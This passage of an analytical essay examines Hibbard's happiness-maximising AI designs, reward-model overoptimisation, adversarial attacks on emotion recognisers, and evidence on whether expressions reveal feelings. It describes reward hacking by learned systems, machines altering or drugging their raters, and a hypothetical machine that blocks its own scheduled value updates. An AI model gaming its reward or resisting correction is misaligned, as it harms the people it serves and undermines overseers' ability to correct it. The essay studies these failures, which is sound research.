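In 2005 Hibbard tried to make the drug less attractive by specifying long-term life satisfaction instead of immediate pleasure. He later gave up happiness as the target. In a 2012 discussion with him about AI safety, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, raised the case of a powerful genie that carries out hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter. Hibbard answered that this view doesn't summarise human values accurately. He argued that reasonable people wouldn't want a universe full of tiny minds enjoying constant pleasure, so a machine with an accurate model of their values wouldn't create one.

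Hibbard also thought that no written summary of human values would be accurate. Linguists had spent generations writing rules of language, but translation programs built on those rules worked poorly. Programs that learned statistically from large amounts of text did better, and Hibbard expected that values, too, would be better learned statistically than written as rules. He also pointed to experiments in which men chose which of two photographed women they found more attractive, and the researchers then secretly handed them the other photograph. Many of the men gave reasons for preferring the photograph they had rejected.

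Muehlhauser agreed that a superintelligent machine could learn human values but doubted that anyone could specify "learn human values and maximise them" as a goal. Hibbard replied that the goal needn't be perfect. He argued that every reasonable person gives human extinction the lowest possible value, so any adequate way of combining people's values will rule it out. Muehlhauser objected that most people think some fates are worse than death, and that many think human extinction would be better than the status quo if it came without much suffering. He added that the machine would still need a definition of "human". Hibbard conceded that he shouldn't have called the range of adequate solutions "broad", but said he was more worried about a machine that works perfectly for a small group of powerful people.

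By 2014 he had turned the idea into equations for two machines. One only watches people talking with simple assistants, each of which deals with a single person, and learns a model of the world that includes those people. The other uses that model to act. It predicts a possible future, asks the simulated version of each person in it to rate their recent experience from 0 to 1, and averages the answers. Simulated parents or guardians answer for young children.

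Because no rating can exceed 1, each person has roughly one vote. Hibbard had dropped his principle of helping the least happy first, partly because he thought no society would accept a machine that ignored everyone else. He put the ratings through a curve that flattens towards the top, so the same increase counts for more when the rating is low. With a square-root curve, raising a rating from 0.04 to 0.16 adds 0.2 to that person's contribution, while raising one from 0.64 to 0.76 adds only about 0.07.

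### Changing the people who do the rating

Hibbard himself pointed out a serious flaw in this design. Each future is rated by people as they would be in that future, so the machine can raise its score by altering them, for example with brain surgery that makes them delighted with anything. He accepted that his 2001 proposal had the same flaw and might lead a machine to alter people so that they expressed more happiness.

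A model-based utility function does not solve this problem, because the machine has corrupted the source of the score by altering the people who give it. The altered people really exist and would give the future a 1, and the model predicts this correctly.

Hibbard's remedy is to let people as they are now rate the future. He writes the utility function with three arguments, which in slightly simplified form (leaving out the curve) is

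$$U(h_m, h_x, h') = \sum_{z'} P(z' \mid h', q_m)\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} u_d(h_x)\big(h_d(z')\big)$$

$h_m$ is the history from which the machine learned its model $q_m$. $h'$ is the possible future, and each $z'$ is one way the world might turn out in it. $D$ is the set of people, $|D|$ is their number, and $h_d(z')$ is what happens to person $d$. The middle argument $h_x$ fixes the moment from which $d$'s values are taken. The flawed version takes them from the future, so Hibbard sets $h_x = h_m$ to take them from the present instead.

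Suppose the machine compares two futures:

| Future | Average rating by people as they would be then | Average rating by people as they are now |
|---|---|---|
| Better hospitals | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Surgery that makes everyone content with anything | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The machine operates on everybody if it uses the ratings in the middle column, but builds hospitals if it uses those in the last column. For the same reason, it won't put people on the euphoric drug if most of them, while sober, would hate the idea of spending their lives on it. It also has no incentive to campaign to redefine happiness as a placid expression, because it no longer gains anything by changing people's future opinions. Mannequins don't help either, because $D$ contains only people who exist now.

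This is the best of Hibbard's repairs because it removes the incentive to alter people without needing a list of forbidden operations.

### What the three-argument function leaves open

People's values change, and Hibbard didn't want a machine to serve their old values forever. He asked whether anyone today would like to live under the prejudices of past centuries. He therefore proposed that the machine relearn people's values from time to time, perhaps at every step, and update $D$ by a consensus of its previous members, though this brings back the circularity of having the current humans decide who is human.

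Relearning also conflicts with the machine's goal. Suppose an update is due on 1 January. In December the machine rates every future by December's values, but it can predict that after the update it will serve whatever people want by then. If their wishes are likely to drift, it can protect December's values by keeping people from changing their minds, or by removing the update from its own program. The three-argument function can therefore lead the machine to keep people as they are, even though it removes the incentive to make them easier to please. Hibbard recognised the conflict between the machine's current goal and later updates, and proposed a further design to deal with it, in which the machine models itself.

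The present-day judges also have to understand futures they will never live through. In Hibbard's scheme, the machine builds an interactive simulation of a short stretch of the future, and the simulated version of a present-day person explores and rates it. He admits that this is less accurate than real experience, but expects people on average to give catastrophes low ratings.

Visitors would probably give a catastrophic future a low rating if they could see the catastrophe. But after the surgery in the example, the streets might be full of cheerful people who tell any visitor that they have never been happier. A visitor who doesn't know about the surgery might rate that future 0.9. This could happen without the machine deceiving anybody on purpose. It searches an enormous number of futures for the highest rating, and some will look much better on a short visit than they would be to live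 in.

Hibbard's equations would also take more computing power than the universe contains, so any real machine would have to approximate them, using simpler models of people and a sample of the possible outcomes. The machine would then rely on a rough simulation of a person to visit the future and approve of it, and the real person would never have seen that future.

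## What optimisation does to a learned recogniser

Even after Hibbard's repairs, the machine carries out whichever plan a learned model rates highest, so the model has to be right about the plans that the search selects. How much error the designers can tolerate depends on how the machine adds up the scores and on the resources that different outcomes require.

### A budget for happiness

In this invented example, a machine has a budget of 1,000,000 and three things to spend it on:

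| Purchase | Price | Score each | Number the budget buys | Summed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy life | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Drugged smile | 10 | 0.9 | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| Replica | 0.01 | 0.001 | 100,000,000 | 100,000 |

The recogniser ranks the three correctly and gives the replica a thousandth of the score of a happy life. But a replica takes a hundred-thousandth of the resources, so replicas yield a hundred times the score for the same resources. A machine that maximises the total score therefore makes only replicas.

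Suppose the machine averages the score over 10,000 real people, who all score 0 if it does nothing. Replicas no longer count because they aren't among the 10,000. Spending the whole budget on happy lives would give them to 1,000 people and bring the average to 0.1. Drugging everybody costs only 100,000 and brings it to 0.9. Giving somebody a happy life instead of the drug costs another 990, so the remaining 900,000 is enough for about 909 people. The highest-scoring plan gives those people happy lives and drugs the rest.

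| Scoring rule | Best plan | What the rule cures |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all scores | 100 million replicas | Nothing |
| Sum, with scores below 0.5 counted as 0 | 100,000 drugged smiles | Replicas |
| Average over 10,000 real people | About 909 happy lives and 9,091 drugged smiles | Replicas |
| The same average, with a drugged smile scored below 0.01 | 1,000 happy lives | Replicas and drugging |

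The result in the last row requires a much better recogniser. The drug costs a hundredth as much as a happy life, so the machine stops buying it only when a drugged smile scores less than a hundredth as much as a genuine one. Even with that recogniser, the machine gives 9,000 people nothing.

The resources needed to produce each result also change as the machine becomes more capable. If a replica took 1 unit of resources instead of 0.01, the total for replicas would be only 1,000, far below that for drugged smiles. A drop in the resources needed is therefore one way a recogniser's mistakes can show up late, as Yudkowsky warned.

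### Errors on ordinary photographs

Expression recognisers make many mistakes even when nobody is searching for them. *Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) compares recent recognisers on photographs with seven possible labels. The best accuracies are 92.2% on RAF-DB, a collection of faces from the internet, 67.5% on the larger AffectNet, and 61.9% on SFEW, whose faces come from films.

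Many of the people pictured in these collections were posing. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, examined about 380 images from each of two collections and judged 46.5% of the AffectNet sample and 35.3% of the RAF-DB sample to be posed. They used rough criteria, counting a smile as posed if the cheeks weren't raised and judging other expressions by signs such as a famous actor or a plain studio background. But if their estimates are even approximately right, a recogniser trained on these images partly learns what people do when they want to look happy.

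Khan and Stinson also ran two recognisers, one trained on each collection, on photographs from a third, FairFace. Among the faces classified as angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous, 23.4% of those onlookers had labelled white were smiling, compared with 33% of those labelled Black, 35.6% of those labelled East Asian and 37.7% of those labelled Southeast Asian. These are shares of the negative results, so they don't give the chance that a particular smile is misread. A machine rewarded by such a recogniser would get less reward for pleasing people whose smiles it often classifies as negative, which would push the machine towards pleasing others instead.

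Some surface features come from the people who label the images. *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (2021) found that annotators labelled men and women "happy" at different rates when their faces showed the same muscle movements, and labelled younger people "happy" more often. It found no systematic bias between racial groups, so the gap that Khan and Stinson report may have another cause.

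The recogniser can also pick up a misleading cue by itself. *Uncovering the Bias in Facial Expressions* (2020) describes a model that apparently used the chin and mouth to detect forehead movement. In *Facing Asymmetry* (2024), Büchner and colleagues altered synthetic faces and found that a face's symmetry causally affects the output of expression classifiers. This bears on Yudkowsky's example of the person with burns over half their face, whose smile is real but lopsided.

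Researchers found all of these errors on ordinary faces or planned variations of them. A search for high scores goes further afield.

### Inputs built to fool a recogniser

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered, often very slightly, to make a model give the wrong output. A common way to build one uses the gradient, which shows for each pixel whether brightening it would raise or lower the score. In the version that raises the score, the attacker computes

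$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x f(x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the original image, $f$ is the recogniser, $\nabla_x f(x)$ is the gradient and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the change. Every pixel moves by the same small amount in whichever direction helps.

A simple calculation shows why this works. Take an image of 256 by 256 pixels, which has 65,536 of them, with brightness from 0 to 1. Suppose that taking any one pixel from black to white changes the score by just 0.001, up or down. If the attacker moves every pixel by 0.01 in the helpful direction, the score rises by

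$$65{,}536 \times 0.001 \times 0.01 \approx 0.66$$

This would raise a score from 0.2 to 0.86, although a person would hardly notice the difference. If the same small changes went in random directions, most would cancel out, and the score would typically move by less than 0.003. A tester who adds random noise to photographs might therefore conclude that the recogniser is very stable.

Real recognisers aren't this simple, but attackers use the same idea on them. *Emotion Diffusion Classifier* runs several attacks on RAF-DB, including one that follows the gradient in repeated steps and another, called Square, that tries random changes and keeps those that work. Square needs only the recogniser's scores, which a machine in training receives anyway. Speech emotion recognisers have the same weakness. *A Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks against Speech Emotion Recognition Models* (2024)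 altered male and female voices by very similar amounts and found significant differences in the recogniser's resulting accuracy.

An adversarial photograph shows that a recogniser can misread a face after a very small change to the image, but a machine would still have to show the recogniser the altered image. Robot training is a closer parallel to Hibbard's design, because a model scores the robot's observed behaviour. *CriticHack* (2026) cites evidence that one such model, RoboReward, gave credit to robots that had handled the wrong object, and that this affected their training. In its own experiments, *CriticHack* found that evaluation could hide a visual reward model's errors on the cases that optimisation amplifies.

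### Drawing a face and finding the most face-like image

Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile, because a goal that omits one component of it can lead to a terrible future. If the goal left out boredom, for example, the future that best satisfied it might be a single perfect moment repeated for ever. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose doesn't look human at all, yet image generators trained on photographs hardly ever leave the nose out. She shows eight unselected faces from the website This Person Does Not Exist, all with noses, and remembers seeing only one failure there, a face made of neon green goo.

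Grace's explanation is that people leave things out when they work from memory. A child drawing a face may forget the nose, and somebody writing down human values may forget boredom. A system that learns from thousands of examples makes smaller errors, which shrink further with more data. Grace finds it plausible that a machine that learned her values as well as machines have learned faces would carry them out better than she does.

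This is a good argument for learning values from examples, which is what Hibbard wanted. The reply comes from Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. They agree that some errors are harmless. Let $U$ be the true value of an outcome and $U'$ the learned value, and suppose the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. If $s^*$ is the outcome that is truly best and $s'$ is the one the machine chooses because it has the highest learned value, then

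$$U(s') \ge U'(s') - \varepsilon \ge U'(s^*) - \varepsilon \ge U(s^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

so the machine loses at most $2\varepsilon$ by using the learned value.

But the bound must hold for every outcome the machine could choose. Jenner and Treutlein expect a learned value to be nearly right in normal situations and completely wrong in a few, such as when the machine has tampered with the sensors so that everything looks fine. In the budget example, the recogniser overrates each replica by only 0.001, but overrates the whole plan by 100,000 because the plan contains a hundred million replicas.

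Jenner and Treutlein also think that the faces show less than Grace suggests. The website's generator samples at random from something close to the range of faces in its training photographs. During training, a second network called a discriminator scores how real each image looks. Somebody could instead search for the image with the highest possible discriminator score. Jenner and Treutlein say that this image isn't a face, but the generator never draws such images.

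Drawing faces and scoring them are different abilities. *Emotion Diffusion Classifier* turned the image generator Stable Diffusion into an expression recogniser by testing which caption best helped it predict the noise added to a photograph. Without further training, it chose the right label out of seven for 26.3% of RAF-DB faces. Training on labelled expressions raised this to 90.1%, so the generator can also learn to score faces, but that accuracy was again measured on ordinary photographs.

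In the online discussion of Grace's list, a defender objected that nobody makes pictures of faces by maximising face-likeness, so the most face-like image is irrelevant. Even a generator's most typical output, produced by setting its random input to the central value, is a normal face. A critic answered that someone who wants an excellent essay wants the one that ranks highest on quality, not the most typical one, so their measure of quality has to be right about essays that score unusually high.

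Each is right about a different kind of machine. A machine that imitates kind people can rely on sampling, though it won't do much better than they do. Hibbard's machine picks the plan with the highest forecast, so the critic's point applies to it.

Best-of-$n$ sampling lies between plain sampling and a full search. The system draws $n$ candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, so $n = 1$ is plain sampling, and larger values of $n$ come closer to a full search. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is worthless but outscores all the rest. A test on 100 random candidates will miss the problem 99% of the time. Best-of-100 will pick a worthless candidate only about 1% of the time, but best-of-10,000 will pick one about 63% of the time.

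### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used reward models, which score a reply by predicting how much people would prefer it. Like Hibbard's recogniser for faces, a reward model for text is learned, and another system tries to maximise its score.

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much. This "gold" model compared pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the results. They then optimised a language model for the proxy score while tracking its gold score.

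They measured optimisation by how far the policy had moved from where it started. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to produce the new policy's own replies. For best-of-$n$ it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, with natural logarithms. Writing $d$ for its square root, they found that the gold score $R$ follows

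$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d)$$

for best-of-$n$ sampling and

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

for reinforcement learning. $R$ is 0 for the starting policy, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back down.

With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = 2.5$ with a gold score of 1.25, which requires choosing the best of about 1,400 replies. At $d = 5$ the gain is gone, and beyond that the optimised policy is worse than the original. Reaching $d = 5$ would require choosing the best of about 200 billion replies, so best-of-$n$ is a fairly weak search. The researchers derived the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then successfully predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

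The fall is more interesting than the rise, because random error in the proxy can't easily explain it. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed around 0. The expected gold score at a proxy score of $\hat{x}$ is then

$$\hat{x}\;\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

If the two variances are equal, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold score on average, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall they observed mainly to replies unlike any in the training data. If longer answers were always better in training, for instance, the proxy will keep giving longer answers higher scores well after the extra length has stopped helping.

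A larger proxy had a smaller $\beta$, so its gold score peaked later and higher. More training comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies did little better than chance. A larger policy did not overoptimise more, since the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. This is mildly reassuring for Hibbard, though the researchers compared only these two sizes.

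Gao and colleagues also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose, and that the curves might not hold for models that could. METR's later evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden answers makes this warning important. The experiment also does not cover the gap between what people label as good and what they want. For example, Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model that agreed with those human judges would also have given this a high score.

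### Whether better reward models resist

The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) provide the best recent measurements of what more training data achieves, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, used each one to pick the best of up to 8,192 replies to 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score reached with each proxy.

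The peak rose very slowly with the number of comparisons $M$, roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxies, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is uncertain in that case. Growth was slow for all three proxy sizes, and also when the researchers trained two of those sizes on noisy labels, about a third of which were flipped.

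Aouad and colleagues also prove a ceiling for a simplified model. If $\sigma$ is the spread of true scores among replies, $K$ is the limit on KL divergence, and $p$ is the share of replies relevant to a given prompt, the average gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

As $2pM$ goes from a thousand to a million, the ceiling rises only from about $3.7\sigma$ to $5.3\sigma$. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(1+2pM)$, more optimisation can't raise the ceiling and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. For best-of-$n$, the number of candidates worth considering therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

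That would be a serious problem for a machine that searches through more futures than people could ever compare. But the proof assumes that each reply's true score is independent of all the others, so comparing two replies gives no information about a third. Real recognisers can generalise from the faces they were trained on to new ones, so the theorem doesn't set a limit for them. However, the experiments show similarly slow growth in real models, which were free to generalise.

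Evaluators that reason better are not necessarily more robust when another system optimises against them, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested models that score each step of a chain of reasoning. Policies trained on those scores earned near-perfect scores while their true accuracy stagnated, and part of the gain in reward came from stylistic shortcuts.

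These results support Hibbard's expectation that recognisers would improve, but not his hope that a good enough recogniser would solve the problem. With larger models and more data, the peak comes after more optimisation, but the system optimising against the recogniser may improve faster than the recogniser does.

### Remedies and their measured effects

The most common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy moves away from its starting behaviour, where the reward model is most reliable. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty helped about as much as stopping the training early. For a given distance from the starting policy, it produced a higher proxy score but no measurable improvement in the gold score. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. A penalty can prevent the gold score from falling if somebody knows where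 that score peaks. It also limits how much good the system can do, and *PIRA* (2025) notes that such constraints often leave some of a model's potential unused.

Fresh labels help more, at least on paper. People judge what the optimised policy now produces, and the designers train a new reward model on those judgements before continuing. Hibbard's recogniser that keeps learning is a version of this. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds adds

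$$\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$$

to the final gold score. At the peak of the single-round curve, the gold score is exactly $\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d$, so two rounds would raise it by 69% and four rounds by 139%. Each doubling adds the same amount, which means that every additional round is worth less than the one before. This is a calculation from the fitted curve and assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports the same tendency in actual retraining, which slows overoptimisation with diminishing gains.

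The formula also assumes that the judges are right about the new cases. If the drugged people in the budget example look contented to them, their new labels will confirm the 0.9.

Another remedy is an ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately. The designers can use the lowest score, so that a policy gets a high reward only if every model gives it a high score. This works well when the models make different mistakes. If three recognisers score a replica at 0.001, 0.002 and 0, the lowest score is 0 and the policy gets no reward for making replicas. But models trained on similar labels tend to share mistakes, and if all three score a drugged smile at 0.9, the ensemble does too. *PIRA* describes the protection from ensembles as partial. It also lists methods that average the models' internal weights or estimate how uncertain a score is, and describes many existing methods as complex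 and hard to apply.

Designers can also correct a known bias. In language models, the obvious one is length, since reward models often score long answers higher. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, correcting for length did not reduce overoptimisation and might have made it worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes the general problem that removing a single bias redirects the optimisation pressure to others.

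The budget example works the same way. Suppose the designers discover the drugging and teach the recogniser to score a drugged smile at 0. If the machine can pay people 20 each to hold a smile, and the recogniser scores a paid smile at 0.7, the machine will pay all 10,000 people and spend the remaining 800,000 on making about 816 of them happy.

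## How much expressions reveal about feelings

When a recogniser scores a smile that someone is paid to give at 0.7, its designers can train it to do better only if something in the face or voice distinguishes that smile from a happy one. Even a recogniser that read every muscle movement and change of tone without error could detect feelings only to the extent that people show them. Psychologists have argued for decades about how faithfully people do.

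### The evidence for a link

The psychologist Paul Ekman proposed six basic emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) and held that people in all cultures can recognise them in the face. According to *Facial Expressions and Self-Reported Emotions When Viewing Nature Images*, his main evidence was that members of very different Western and Eastern cultures largely agreed on which emotion word fits which face. His theory allows for happy people who don't smile, since people can suppress an expression and local custom affects how much they show.

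Agreement about photographs shows how people read faces, and the photographed faces are usually posed. Lisa Feldman Barrett, the best-known critic of Ekman's theory, accepts that Westerners choose the expected word from a list about 85% of the time, but argues that the evidence for universal expressions disappears with small changes to the method. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little sign of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of Tanzania.

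The psychologist Alan Cowen and his colleagues avoid posed photographs by applying machine learning to very large collections of natural behaviour. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2020) analysed 6 million videos from 144 countries for 16 types of expression in thousands of contexts, such as weddings, fireworks and sporting competitions. Each expression had its own pattern of contexts, and 70% of this pattern held across 12 regions of the world.

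This is good evidence that people in different places make similar facial expressions on similar occasions. But it doesn't link those expressions to feelings, because nobody in the videos reported what they felt. A bored guest who smiles for the wedding photographer strengthens the association between smiles and weddings as much as the delighted bride does. Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game* makes the same point about inner experience, and adds that the raters whose judgements trained the software were all English speakers in India.

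### One face or a thousand

A later study, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024), did ask people how they felt. It collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching 2,185 short videos of births, accidents, practical jokes, landscapes and other subjects. The viewers picked the emotions they had felt from a list of 34 and rated how strong each one was. Human raters and a neural network then described the viewers' faces without any information about what the viewers were watching, and the researchers used these descriptions to predict the feelings each video evoked.

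The predictions correlated with the average reported feeling at 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan when enough faces were averaged together. Using a recording of just one viewer lowered the correlations with that same average to 0.26 and 0.14.

The paper's formula for averaging explains the difference. Let $r_1^2$ be the share of the variation in average expression that one viewer's face captures. For $N$ viewers, the share is

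$$r_N^2 = \frac{N s}{1 + N s}, \qquad s = \frac{r_1^2}{1 - r_1^2}$$

In the United States $r_1^2$ was 0.145, so ten faces capture about 63% of the variation and fifty capture 89%. In Japan it was only 0.031, so ten faces capture 24% and fifty capture 62%.

Hibbard's machine could therefore learn quite well from a crowd's faces whether a festival was a success. But he wanted it to care for each person as a mother does and to help the unhappiest first, so it would need to know who is unhappiest. The low figures for a single viewer don't settle whether it could, because they measure how well one person's face predicts what other people felt, and they are low partly because viewers felt different things about the same video. When the researchers compared faces with the same viewers' own reports, about 70% of what expression explained was specific to the individual. They couldn't say how accurate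 such predictions are in absolute terms, because they didn't know how consistently people report their feelings.

The study also tested faces under favourable conditions. Some people in a pilot had said they suppressed their reactions, so the researchers told participants to use their faces expressively and let others understand their feelings, an instruction that people watching television alone do not receive.

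Averaging doesn't remove a bias that a whole population shares. A model fitted to American faces and applied to Japanese ones predicted Japanese feelings at a correlation of 0.01, which is useless. The main problem was intensity, since expressions of joy were over 60% more pronounced in North America and Europe than in Japan. When the researchers rescaled each country's expressions to the same average and spread, the correlation rose to 0.67. (The Japanese sample had only 61 people, though each watched about 274 videos.)

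Rescaling makes the average expression in each country equal, so for a machine that serves both, it also erases any real difference in average happiness between them. Without rescaling, the machine may score Japanese restraint as unhappiness. The designers would need other evidence, such as what people say about their lives, to estimate how much of the gap in expression comes from restraint.

### How often the expected face appears

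Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research on facial expressions in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They set out three conditions an expression must meet before anyone can infer an emotion from it. Reliability means that the expression usually appears when the emotion does, specificity means that it seldom appears otherwise, and generalisability means that both hold across situations and cultures. They conclude that people smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but not reliably or specifically enough to justify inferring how someone feels from a smile.

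The 2018 version of a meta-analysis covered 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people showed the predicted expression in 22% of emotional episodes, and the figure did not exceed 35% for any emotion.

The published version of *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) separates complete expressions from partial ones. The complete predicted expression accompanied its emotion 13% of the time. Counting partial expressions raised this to 23%. The strength of the reported emotion correlated with the strength of the expression at 0.30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

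*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a published comment, argues that these numbers support the link. It points out that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of the pooled effects in that field and personality psychology. It also objects that the main analyses left out studies of amusement, which it classes as happiness, and studies that follow the same person through several emotions. It predicts that including them would make the effects larger.

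The comment is right that an association exists, but an effect can be large by the standards of social psychology and still tell a machine very little about one person. Suppose that feelings and expressions are both normally distributed and correlate at $r$. If a machine looks at two people and picks the one who smiles more, the chance that it has picked the happier one is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

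At $r = 0.30$ this is 60%, where a coin would be right 50% of the time.

Expressions seem to reveal more about feelings in studies that follow the same person. In *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions in competitive tennis*, the strength of players' positive feelings after winning a point correlated at 0.58 with the strength of their positive expressions. For negative feelings and expressions after losing a point, the correlation was 0.64. At 0.58, someone comparing a player's expressions after two winning points would pick the happier moment 70% of the time. A machine that observed a person for years could make many such comparisons and learn, for example, that a raised eyebrow from that person means as much as laughter from someone else. But the tennis players had just won or lost a point in front of other people, and the link may be weaker in less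 dramatic situations, which make up much of life.

The meta-analysis also tests only the expressions that theorists had predicted. Keltner, Tracy and colleagues (2019), in *What Basic Emotion Theory Really Says for the Twenty-First Century Study*, complain that critics concentrate on the face and on six emotions. A learned recogniser can use any movement that helps, so it could learn more than the 13% suggests. But the 13% does count against any recogniser whose labels assume that a particular face means a particular feeling.

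### Smiles without happiness

The meta-analysis couldn't give an overall figure for specificity, because most studies don't report how often people make the expression without feeling the emotion. For Hibbard's machine that number matters at least as much. If $H$ means that a person is happy and $S$ that the person smiles, then

$$P(H\mid S) = \frac{P(S\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(S\mid H)\,P(H) + P(S\mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}$$

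Suppose people are happy half the time and smile in 35% of their happy moments. If they also smile in 10% of their other moments, 78% of their smiles occur when they are happy. If politeness raises that 10% to 30%, the share drops to 54%, which is barely above the 50% chance that they are happy at any given moment.

The Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes as well as lifting the mouth, hasn't solved this problem, though researchers long hoped it would. Many people regard it as a spontaneous sign of real happiness, but Barrett and colleagues report that people can produce it on purpose when they aren't happy, and often use it to signal friendliness or submission. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches, only 8 of 55 in one and 25 of 119 in the other produced a Duchenne smile. Whether a fighter was interacting with the audience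 predicted the smile better than how happy he said he was. If smiles work this way more generally, a machine could get more of them by giving people an audience than by making them happier.

Even actors vary a great deal in how they show emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios and found moderate reliability and specificity for only three of 13 emotions. Hibbard's choice, happiness, was one of the three, so it is among the easier emotions to read.

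The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. An online review, *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, concludes that each is right to reject a view the other doesn't quite hold. Cowen's group now agrees with Barrett that facial movements don't correspond one for one to emotional states, but still disagrees with her about how much an expression's meaning changes between cultures. The group's best evidence is its finding that differences in intensity explain most of the gap between Japan and the United States.

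### Whose account counts as the truth

A recogniser's measured accuracy depends on what testers compare its output with. The ideal comparison would be a physical measurement of the emotion itself, but nobody has one. In anger, for example, the skin's electrical conductance may rise, fall or stay the same. Barrett and colleagues therefore argue that "accuracy" in this field always means agreement with somebody's judgement, whether the scientist's, an onlooker's or the person's own. People's own reports are imperfect too, since some people can't put their feelings into words and others don't notice them, but they are still the closest thing available to the feeling Hibbard cared about.

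In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) show how much it matters whether emotion labels come from onlookers or from the speakers themselves. They trained models on podcast clips that onlookers had labelled for valence and activation (another name for arousal). They then tested the models on collections including MuSE, a set of 273 unscripted monologues whose speakers rated their own feelings immediately afterwards.

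The researchers scored agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient,

$$\rho_c = \frac{2\rho\,\sigma_x \sigma_y}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + (\mu_x - \mu_y)^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and spread of each set of ratings. It is 1 only if the two sets are identical. Scores that rise and fall exactly with the speaker's but are always one standard deviation too high get 0.67.

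| Source of the ratings | Activation: agreement with onlookers | Activation: agreement with speakers | Valence: agreement with onlookers | Valence: agreement with speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human onlookers | – | −0.18 | – | 0.35 |
| Model that hears the voice | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Model that reads the words | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.32 |

The model that hears the voice had learned to judge excitement much as onlookers do, and this told it almost nothing about how excited the speakers felt. On valence, both models came nearly as close to the speakers as human onlookers did. A company that tested these models only against onlookers would have thought them much better than they were. (The onlooker figures for the models are for short segments and the speaker figures are for whole monologues, but averaging the segments didn't rescue activation.)

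The second test collection, IEMOCAP, gave much better results. Its speakers were acting, and they rated themselves later, while watching their own recordings. Onlookers agreed with these ratings at 0.56 for activation and 0.78 for valence. El-Tawil and colleagues think the delay explains much of the difference. Someone who watches a video of herself sees and hears the same things as any other viewer, so her report may be partly an onlooker's judgement. Designers who want to train on self-reports therefore have to decide when to collect them.

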